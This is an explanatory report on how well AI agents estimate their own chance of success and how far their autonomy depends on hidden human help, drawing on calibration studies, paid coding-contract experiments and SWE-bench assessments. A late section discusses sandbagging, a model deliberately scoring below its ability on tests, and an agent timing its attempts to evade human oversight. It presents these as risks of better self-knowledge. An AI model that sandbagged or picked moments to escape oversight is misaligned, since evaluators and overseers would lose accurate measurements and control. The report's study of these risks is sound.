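# How well AI agents judge their own abilities, and how far their autonomy depends on people

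## What it means to know one's limits and to act without help

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that uses tools in a loop to work towards a goal over many steps. For example, it might read a file, run a command and use the result to choose its next step. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers and do research on the web, and people give them work that nobody plans to check line by line. These people rely on the agent's estimate of whether it can complete the task, called its capability self-assessment, and on their own estimate of how much of the finished work the agent itself did.

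Suppose someone asks an agent on Monday to file an expense claim by Friday, and the agent has no login for the finance system. Nobody loses anything if it reports this on Monday, but if it predicts success and on Friday hands over a form it never filed, the claim misses the deadline. Now suppose a shop owner finds her accounts up to date every morning and credits the software, when in fact a bookkeeper at the software company corrects the entries overnight. Her accounts are fine, but when the company lets the bookkeeper go, she will find out that the software couldn't keep them that way by itself.

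The two problems meet in the second example, where the agent can do the accounts with the bookkeeper's help but may not be able to without it. The agent also relies on a less visible kind of help, its scaffold or harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that people or programs put around a model to make it an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness determines what the model sees at each step, how its tool calls run, which outputs pass a check, and when to retry, escalate or stop. Success depends on the model, the scaffold and the helpers together, so an agent can't give a fixed answer about what it can do unless all three are specified.

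The word "agent" has no standard definition, so it does not help much here. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a model directs its own process and use of tools. A product that relies on a bookkeeper does not meet OpenAI's definition but might well meet Anthropic's.

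### Scoring a self-assessment

The usual way to measure self-assessment is to ask a system for a probability and compare it with what happens. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes two such estimates. In-advance confidence is the probability of success that a system states before it attempts a task. After-the-fact confidence is the probability that its work is correct, stated once the work is done. In-advance confidence matters most where failure has serious consequences, because it is the only estimate available in time to prevent an attempt. But as Barkan et al. point out, a failed step in a cyberattack can expose the attacker, so an agent that foresees its failures is also a better tool for misuse.

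Such forecasts can be assessed for overconfidence, calibration and discrimination. Overconfidence is the mean stated probability minus the base rate, the share of tasks that the system completes. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the tasks rated at 70% should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. It does not depend on whether the probabilities are too high overall.

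Three scores measure discrimination, calibration or both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error measures only calibration. To compute it, one groups the forecasts, finds the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score measures both. It is the average of (p − c)², where p is the forecast and c is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

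Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and solve the same four. Agent A reports a confidence of 0.8 for every task. Agent B reports 0.9 for the four it solves and 0.7 for the six it fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean forecast | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Overconfidence | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.298 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 |

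Agent A's forecasts all fall into one group, with an average of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.4, so its calibration error is 0.40. Agent B's fall into two groups. All four tasks in the group at 0.9 succeed, a gap of 0.1, and all six in the group at 0.7 fail, a gap of 0.7. Weighting each gap by its share of the tasks gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46. Slightly perversely, B has the larger error because it separates its successes from its failures. A's forecasts are too low for its successes and too high for its failures, and these errors partly cancel within its single group. Each of B's groups contains only successes or only failures, so its errors don't cancel.

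B is still the more useful agent. A user who watches it for a while learns that it succeeds when it reports 0.9 and fails when it reports 0.7, and can then hand over the four tasks that will work and keep the other six. A user can also learn to read A's 0.8 as 0.4, which makes A's calibration perfect, but A still doesn't help in choosing between tasks.

However, the user needs the track record. Someone who takes the numbers at face value and delegates every task rated above 0.5 gets six failures from either agent. Neither agent does well on the Brier score either, since a forecaster who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

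Real forecasts show the same asymmetry between the two faults. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) took one coding model's after-the-fact forecasts and applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve to forecasts and their outcomes. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but this rescaling doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so their AUROC stayed at 0.58. Overconfidence is therefore easy to correct from outside if past results are available, but poor discrimination is not, because the forecasts never contained the information needed to tell successes from failures.

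### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

This way of questioning language models goes back largely to a paper from the AI company Anthropic (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used two quantities, P(True) and P(IK). P(True) is the probability that an answer already written down is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, which the model estimates from the question alone. These correspond roughly to after-the-fact and in-advance confidence.

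To train a model to predict P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 of its answers to each of many trivia questions and counted how many were right. If 20 of the 30 were right, the true P(IK) for that question was two thirds. They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict this share before answering. P(IK) depends only on how often the model is right, regardless of how it reaches its answers. For example, a model that picks numbers at random scores about 0.75 when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, an example the researchers credit to Owain Evans.

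On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864. The skill only partly carried over to other material. When trained on trivia alone, the model had an AUROC of 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on a story-completion test, where it gave low probabilities to nearly everything.

P(IK) may also measure self-knowledge or just a sense of which questions are hard for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate these by comparing two equally large models trained on different data, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. The scores therefore carry some information about the particular model, but the gaps of about 0.06 are small,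 and much of what P(IK) otherwise measures may well be general difficulty.

One of their examples shows how help can change a model's estimate of its own ability. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model put P(IK), the probability that it knew the answer, at 18%. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. The model itself had not changed. Its estimate reflected what it could do with the material available, as a good self-assessment should.

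Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea from answers to actions with P(IS), the probability "that I succeed". For a task t, a model M and the information I available when someone asks, they define it as

P(IS) = P(an agent running on M succeeds at t | I).

P(IS) covers the whole sequence of edits, commands and test runs needed for a task such as fixing a bug, where any step can go wrong, unlike a question such as the capital of France, which only takes recall. The estimate may be based on the task description alone, or also on half-finished work or a complete solution, so it can be made before, during or after the attempt. The "I" in the name is a little imprecise, because the agent that makes the estimate may be a separate one, with different instructions, that shares only the underlying model with the agent doing the work.

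### How much the scaffold changes

The formula has a place for the model and none for the scaffold. That would be harmless if scaffolds made little difference.

The harness, the software that runs a model on a task, can make an enormous difference to the model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra's scores on its benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best score was 62.7% under the standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% under a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. At the low reasoning-effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

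OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the mechanism two months earlier for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but ARC Prize now publishes both results for each model, because one measures how models compare under the same minimal interface and the other measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

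Memory matters unusually much in games, but the pattern holds elsewhere too. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a controlled comparison on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, Starace (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. He had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data contradicted this. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that, on long tasks and among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the choice of model. Theirs is a position paper that takes much of its evidence from public leaderboards and company reports, but some of the gaps are hard to explain away. On one set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

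*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score. This is worse for self-assessment than a shift in the average, because an agent could be right about its overall success rate and wrong about many individual tasks. The set of solved tasks may change because a model uses different methods in different scaffolds, and different methods fail on different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of a benchmark called CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers in one scaffold from the text output of code it had left unmodified and 3% from looking at a rendered figure. In another scaffold, it used the text output of unmodified code in 21% of runs and a rendered figure in 31%.

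A model is also poorly placed to account for any of this. According to Zhang and colleagues, it never has direct access to the full state of the run, only to the part that the scaffold puts into its context. Unless someone has put that information there, the model can't tell whether the scaffold will retry a failed step, whether a test will catch its mistakes, or whether a person will clean up afterwards. The question "can you do this?" therefore deserves a numerical answer only if it also specifies the scaffold, the tools, and who is on call.

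### Autonomy and the role of the user

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent operates without human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but if it runs in the background all day without supervision, it has a lot of autonomy. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The paper also treats autonomy as something developers choose. A very capable agent can have low autonomy because its developers require it to ask before every action.

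Their scale has five roles that the user can take. To illustrate it, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same across all five. The user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | The user's role | What happens in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers code completions. |
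| 2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan and divide the work. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over any part. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which literature to explore. The user can comment, pause it and request changes, but cannot take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for logins, access keys and sign-off. |
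| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The consultant and approver roles are the easiest to confuse. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve or reject it. Users do not always know which role they are in. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over.

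Feng and colleagues want a third party to certify an agent's level, and they sketch a test for this called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a pass mark, a user steps in, at first only to approve or reject, then with advice, then with more help, until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This is sensible to measure, but the result also depends on how much help the agent needs, while their definition of the levels concerns only how much help its design calls for. For example, an agent that was built to run without a user but fails half its tasks would be at level 5 under the definition and at a lower level under the test.

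How much help an agent needs matters, as well as whether it needs any. For example, two agents might be told to earn money, and one manages it alone while the other manages it only once a user clicks "approve". A pass-or-fail test of autonomous earning would put them in different classes, although in practice they pose much the same risks.

The scale doesn't fully capture cases like the bookkeeper's because it describes only the role of the user, meaning whoever issued the request. The shop owner is an observer, level 5, and everything she can see fits a fully autonomous agent. But the person making the corrections works for the vendor, so the scale leaves them out. Judging autonomy by human involvement requires counting everyone who takes part in the work, whether on the user's side or the vendor's.

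### Does anyone act alone?

Some social scientists would call this way of talking a mistake. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people grant to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings, rather than a property an individual has in some quantity. Observers can reasonably disagree about who or what has it. On this view, talk of AI systems with "increasing agency" makes no sense. Such talk is also convenient for companies, because blame can shift to the model if the model is the agent. Timaite and Castelle also question autonomy, citing Suchman and Weber (2016), who reject the premise that it is an intrinsic capacity of an entity.

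One objection is that people depend on support too. A surgeon needs nurses, an anaesthetist and a working power supply, and a novelist has an editor. If no agent acts without social and technical support, it seems unfair to treat an AI agent's reliance on people as evidence that it isn't really autonomous.

Most of the premise is right, and the scaffold results are good evidence for it, but the problem is hidden dependence, which leads people to form expectations that fail when the help disappears. A surgeon and a chess player who wins with a hidden earpiece both depend on other people, and the surgeon probably depends on more of them. The hospital knows about the surgical team, schedules it and would not have the surgeon operate without it. People who rely on the chess player's rating don't know about the earpiece, so the rating will be a poor predictor of his first game without it. The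 illusion of autonomy is the same error applied to AI, in which an observer credits an agent with independent work that depended on human help the observer did not see.

A researcher can overstate an agent's autonomy without intending to. She may restart the agent whenever it stalls, choose the best of twenty outputs, and then sincerely report that it worked on its own for a week. She could see the help she gave but didn't count it. Counting such help also helps with the concern about blame that Timaite and Castelle raise, because holding a company to account requires a list of who did what.

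The remaining part of the objection is the problem of where to stop counting people's help. Every language model depends on the millions of people who wrote its training text, so a count that included them would make all agents equally dependent and could not distinguish between them. A workable rule is to leave out support that is available wherever the agent runs, and to count help that somebody gave on the task at hand and might not give next time. Scaffolds are hard to classify under this rule because they come with a product but not with the model inside it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends treating them according to the claim being made. Someone making a claim about a model should test it in several scaffolds and report how much the conclusions change, while someone judging the system that people will use can treat its scaffold as part of what they are measuring.

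## Language models offered paid coding contracts

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on how well language models predict their own failures. In the first, models predicted whether they could write a short program. In the second, the researchers offered them paid contracts to write such programs. In the third, coding agents updated their predictions while working on longer tasks. The first two experiments used almost no scaffold, only a prompt and a single attempt, so their results describe the models more than any product built on them.

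### Predictions about short programs

The short tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems. Each problem describes a function for the model to write, lists the libraries to use and gives an example. The researchers first showed a model the problem and asked only for the percentage chance that it would solve it in one attempt. They warned the model that a failure after a confident prediction would be very costly, but did not mention overconfidence. The model then attempted the problem in a separate conversation.

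The researchers tested models from three families, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, and ranked each family's members by their average score on four benchmarks. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, which means their predictions separated successes from failures better than chance. Newer and more capable models predicted better only in the Claude family, although the researchers had expected this trend more generally. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

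Overconfidence fell steadily across successive Claude models, but this alone is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. A model that gives itself a 90% chance on every problem is overconfident by 50 points if it solves 40% of them and by only 30 if it solves 60%, even though it is no better at telling which problems it will solve. The family's AUROC also appeared to rise, which is more interesting because better coding doesn't automatically raise AUROC.

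### Nine offers at a dollar each

In the second experiment, the model plays a software contractor. It sees a BigCodeBench problem, states its chance of solving it, and accepts or declines. A correct program earns $1, an incorrect one costs $1, and declining costs nothing. The model gets nine offers in a row, and all earlier offers, programs and results stay in the conversation.

In a companion post, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, set out the arithmetic of such contracts. If the true probability of success is p, the reward is r and the cost of failure is c, the expected profit from accepting is

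p·r − (1 − p)·c.

The expected profit is positive when p > c/(r + c). If success earns a dollar and failure costs a dollar, the expected profit is 2p − 1, so the contractor should accept when p exceeds 0.5. On average, an offer with p = 0.7 earns 40 cents and one with p = 0.3 loses 40 cents.

Profit over many offers depends on how often the contractor accepts tasks it can do (the true positive rate, TPR) and tasks it can't do (the false positive rate, FPR). If f is the share of offers it can do, the average profit per offer is

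r·f·TPR − c·(1 − f)·FPR.

The experiment fixed f at one half, so expected earnings per offer are (TPR − FPR)/2 dollars. A perfect predictor accepts every task it can do and no others, so it earns 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 over nine offers. A contractor that accepts everything, declines everything or decides by coin toss has equal TPR and FPR, so it earns nothing on average.

To give every model even odds of being offered a task it could do, the researchers kept only the 271 problems that all the models had solved and the 193 that all of them had failed. They listed every possible order of nine doable and undoable tasks, which gives 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and filled each place with a random problem of the right kind. Whatever the first eight tasks are, the ninth is doable in half of the sequences, so a model gains nothing by expecting a run of doable or undoable tasks to end. GPT-5.1 and Claude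 Sonnet 4.5 came out after the sequences were built, so the researchers replaced the problems that no longer met these criteria for those two models.

This selection left out the 676 problems on which the models' results differed, which makes the contracts a fairly lenient test. A model could do well just by recognising which problems are hard for language models in general, without knowing its own strengths. Kadavath and colleagues had tried to separate this sort of general knowledge from self-knowledge.

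The models reacted very differently to their results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts over time, and by the fifth offer it accepted about half, as a perfect predictor would. Its profits rose accordingly. GPT-4.1 barely changed its confidence or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most from experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

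Every model was still overconfident on the ninth offer. Each estimated its chance of success at more than 50% on average, though it could complete only half the tasks. This was even though the instructions told the models to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence and to be more judicious afterwards.

### Earning more without telling tasks apart

Sonnet 3.5 earned more on later offers although its AUROC did not improve. To see how this can happen, suppose a model sorts 100 offers into a stronger group of 50, of which it can do 35, and a weaker group of 50, of which it can do 15. It accepts any offer it rates above 0.6. After some failures, it lowers all its ratings by 0.15 but sorts the offers as before.

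| | Before the failures | After the failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the stronger group | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Rating of the weaker group | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Mean rating | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Offers accepted | 100 | 50 |
| Profit | $0 | $20 |

The model is still overconfident by 15 points, but the weaker group now falls below its cut-off. It accepts half the offers, as a perfect predictor would, but 15 of its choices are wrong, so it earns $20 instead of the perfect predictor's $50.

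In the companion post, when Barkan and colleagues took GPT-4.1's estimates at face value and accepted everything it rated above 0.5, they accepted every contract and earned nothing. The best cut-off was 0.97, which earned about 10 cents per offer. A perfect predictor would earn 50 cents, so correcting the overconfidence achieved only a fifth of the possible gain. To earn the rest, GPT-4.1 would have to get better at distinguishing the contracts it would complete from those it would fail.

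Even a good cut-off helps only when the share of doable offers is neither too low nor too high. In the invented example, accepting only the stronger group beats declining everything if more than 30% of offers are doable, and beats accepting everything if fewer than 70% are. Real estimates followed the same pattern in the companion post, where they beat accepting or declining everything only when the share of doable tasks was in a fairly narrow middle range.

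The contracts also gave the models little chance to learn to distinguish tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. A model that declined an offer got no evidence about whether it could have done the task, so the most cautious models collected the least evidence about their limits. Several of the smaller models had a lower AUROC on the ninth offer than on the first.

Seeing a record of a failure can even make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes agents built on six small models that had just made a failed tool call and could see the error message. All six models became more likely to write the same call again. When made to write their most probable next action, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the transcript, which outweighed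 whatever the models took from the error message. This finding concerns repeated actions in small models, so it doesn't explain GPT-4.1's steady confidence, but it shows that a model can see its failures and still not learn from them.

### Whether the decisions followed the estimates

A model could state its confidence and then decide on some other basis. To check this, Barkan and colleagues grouped the offers by the model's running profit and found the cut-off in stated confidence that best separated accepted offers from declined ones in each group. These cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions.

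They then calculated how each model would have to value money for those cut-offs to make sense. Let u(w) be the value of having w dollars, and let p be the cut-off at that point. An agent whose confidence is exactly at its cut-off is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

This gives the value of every other amount, starting from u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. For all the models, value rose with wealth but each further dollar added less, which economists call risk aversion. Most models were less cautious once they had lost more than $2, somewhat like gamblers trying to win back their losses. The researchers concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that inaccurate estimates cost them money.

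This explains the large drops in acceptance, because a cautious model with a high cut-off starts declining offers after only a modest fall in confidence. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, instead attributed the higher profits to increased risk aversion. The published calculation pools early and late offers, so it doesn't show whether the cut-offs moved or which account is right.

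The evidence that the models were rational is also weaker than it looks. The equation above implies that each further dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the one before, where p is the cut-off. This ratio is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so value would have risen with wealth however the models behaved. The finding of risk aversion only means that the cut-offs were above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 would make each dollar worth two thirds of the previous one, which would be strangely cautious for such small bets. The models may have just followed the instruction to decline contracts they weren't confident about, or partly discounted their own inflated estimates.

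The match between the models' confidence and their decisions is better evidence, but if a model accepts almost every contract, its decisions will fit almost any low confidence cut-off. The models also gave their confidence and their decision in the same reply, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They recorded four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, then asked the same questions with that option. Stated confidence helped to predict which questions each model declined, even alongside a second measure of confidence taken from the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the confidence directly, using the difference between the model's internal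 activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference while the model was answering made it abstain less and subtracting it made it abstain more, which shows that confidence affects decisions, at least on quiz questions.

Models' confidence may not affect their decisions enough when mistakes carry large penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer and deducted a penalty for a wrong one. By the same rule as for the contracts, a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds 0.5 when the penalty is 1 point, 0.91 when it is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100. The models answered nearly every question, whatever the penalty. On hard exam questions, their decisions mostly fitted their stated confidence when the penalty was 5 points or less, but not when it was 10 or more. Telling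 the models to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

The models' stated confidence was still useful when Wang and colleagues applied the rule to it themselves. All ten models then scored better on the hardest exam at high penalties. The coding contracts always had even stakes, so they don't show what the same models would do if a failure cost ten times as much as a success earned.

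### Estimates during longer tasks

Barkan and colleagues expected agents to predict their success better as they worked on a task and learned more about it. Their third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes an issue in existing code. They gave 499 of the tasks to five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off as two. The agents could make up to 70 tool calls per task. They estimated their chance of eventually succeeding after each call and gave a final estimate after submitting their work. The researchers told them in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than fixing the issue.

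Most of the predictions did not improve as hoped. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall partway through coding tasks in a different set-up, so confidence doesn't always rise steadily as models work.

Discrimination improved over the course of the task for all the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 with reasoning on. For the Sonnet models, it improved at first and then fell below its starting point. These models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, but then their confidence gradually rose on tasks they would fail, which narrowed the gap between the two. Several Sonnet models recovered some discrimination when the researchers asked them to review their submitted work.

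The curves need some care at later steps because they combine agents that were still working with agents that had stopped. An agent that submitted early kept its last estimate for all the remaining steps.

The researchers had also expected reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to be better at noticing when an attempt was going wrong. On both overconfidence and discrimination, the four they tested did no better than the other models, and some did worse.

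### How far the results reach

All three experiments used coding tasks, but overconfidence also occurs outside coding. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79%, with a wider gap on harder questions.

Switching reasoning off is a more serious limit on the first two experiments. The researchers had little choice, since a reasoning model could have solved a short problem in its hidden reasoning before giving its "prediction". But the results describe models that had to give a number immediately and write the program without reasoning first, which is not how people normally use them. The third experiment allowed reasoning but did not test whether models learned from one task to the next. The researchers never offered a reasoning model a series of long contracts, which would be closest to real work.

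It is also hard to say how good a given AUROC is. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* acknowledges that easy and hard problems in BigCodeBench may be inherently hard to tell apart, and the researchers had no human results for comparison. They cite a study by Cash and colleagues (2025) in which models discriminated about as well as people, or better, on trivia and hand-drawn pictures. The models' scores in that study were similar to those on the coding tasks, so "poor self-knowledge" here means poor compared with a perfect predictor, but perhaps not compared with a person.

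The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The lack of a trend among GPT models up to GPT-5.1 is a poor basis for predicting how later ones will perform, particularly if developers start training for this skill. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding a small agent for accurate confidence helped it predict earlier which tasks it would fail.

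### Why better self-knowledge is also a risk

An agent that judges its own abilities accurately wastes less of its user's money. It is also more dangerous if it is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or if its user means harm. Barkan and colleagues argue that agents' poor self-assessment currently limits several such risks.

One such risk is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test, perhaps to avoid restrictions on more capable systems. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions but believes it can solve 90%, and wants to score 45%. It fails half the questions on purpose and tries its best on the others, expecting to get 90% of those right. It gets only 60% of them right, so it scores 30% overall, which may be low enough to look suspicious.

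Barkan and colleagues ran this calculation with real confidence estimates, but did not ask any model to sandbag. If Claude Opus 4 had aimed for GPT-4.1's score, it would have scored well below Llama Scout, the weakest coder in the group. The effect disappears if the model can solve every question, because it then cannot overestimate its score. Barkan and colleagues therefore recommend that tests used for regulation include questions too hard for any current model.

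A second risk is that an agent evades human oversight. If overseers are likely to catch a failed attempt and shut the agent down, an agent that overrates its chances will tend to act too soon. Overconfidence gives less protection here, though, because a patient agent can wait for the few opportunities it rates highest. This works even if all its ratings are too high, as long as those opportunities are more likely to succeed than the rest. In a simplified version of this situation, with coding problems as the opportunities, many of the language models were roughly twice as likely to succeed as they would have been by acting at random. The coding problems did not test whether a model could avoid detection, so this figure is weak evidence of the actual danger.

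The protection may not last, either. A malicious user with a record of a model's past results can correct for its overconfidence, and *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* suggests that future models may learn to do this themselves from published research on overconfidence in models.

Users with good intentions can apply the same correction without teaching it to the agent, but the agent remains just as poor at telling the tasks it will complete from the ones it will fail. If developers train an agent to rank its tasks better so that people can trust it with more work, the agent may also get better at choosing when to misbehave.

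## Coding agents asked for their odds before, during and after a task

In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with longer tasks, the agent doing the work also estimated its own chances of success. Kaddour and colleagues instead had one agent try to change a piece of software and had separate agents running on the same model estimate whether it would succeed or had succeeded.

The researchers picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of fairly large changes to existing software. The average task involves 107 lines of code across about four files, and an attempt can take an agent 15 minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22.

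### What each assessor could see

All the assessors could search the code and read files and version history, but they could not change files or see test results.

The assessor used before the attempt had only the task description and the untouched code. The researchers didn't let it run code because they wanted it to think about how hard the task was, and it might otherwise have fixated on its own partial solution. During the attempt, an assessor read the record of the work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. The researchers asked it to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the worker had found the root cause and whether there were signs of confusion.

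After the attempt, a reviewer saw the task description and the finished patch (the changes to the code), and could explore the software with the patch in place. A second reviewer had the same material but was told to look for bugs, such as unhandled edge cases, before giving a probability.

The average estimates were as follows.

| Point of assessment | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
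| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |

All of these averages are too high except Claude's three quarters of the way through, which is 10 points too low. Individual estimates also erred more often toward overconfidence. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or above, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 0.3.

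### Seeing the patch did not visibly help

Reviewers with a finished patch tended to be slightly worse at telling successes from failures than assessors with only a task description, even though the reviewers had much more to go on. Before the attempt, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. For the standard review of the finished patch, it was 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51, respectively.

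Kaddour and colleagues state this as a plain finding in their abstract for the ICLR machine-learning conference, but their preprint describes it as a tendency. The more cautious wording fits the data better, because all four 95% confidence intervals include 0.5, the score expected from guessing. For GPT, the interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after.

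The difference went the same way for all three models, which is some evidence that it is real. But chance alone would produce that result one time in eight even if the models' results were independent, and they weren't, because every model faced the same 100 tasks. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch gave the reviewers no visible advantage, which is itself surprising.

The researchers suggest that a reasonable-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. A reviewer can read the code, find that it looks sensible and stop there, while an assessor without a patch has to think about what might go wrong.

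Agents are also poor at judging finished work outside software repair. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read data analyses and predicted how often repeating them with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive conclusion. Its predictions correlated with the actual frequencies at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect, but at only 0.18 when there was no effect, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

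### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

One task came from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue whose search results were missing an identifier. The worker's patch added the identifier to the list of fields the software fetches by default. The standard reviewer noted that this matched how the software handled similar identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct.

The bug-finding reviewer traced the data one step further and noticed that the function that assembles the search results didn't include the new field, so the software would fetch the identifier but leave it out of the response. It gave the patch a 25% chance of working, and the patch failed. Both reviewers could have read that function, but only one looked for a reason the patch might not work. The instruction to find bugs doesn't always have this effect. On another task, a bug-finding reviewer raised only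 minor concerns and gave an 85% chance to a patch that failed.

The bug-finding instruction lowered the average estimates of all three models and brought them closer to the true success rates. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. A uniform drop in confidence would also reduce this error, but it wouldn't make the reviewer any better at choosing between patches. To choose better, the reviewer has to lower its ratings of bad patches by more than its ratings of good ones.

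Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured the drop in confidence separately for patches that worked and patches that failed.

| | Drop for working patches | Drop for failed patches | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

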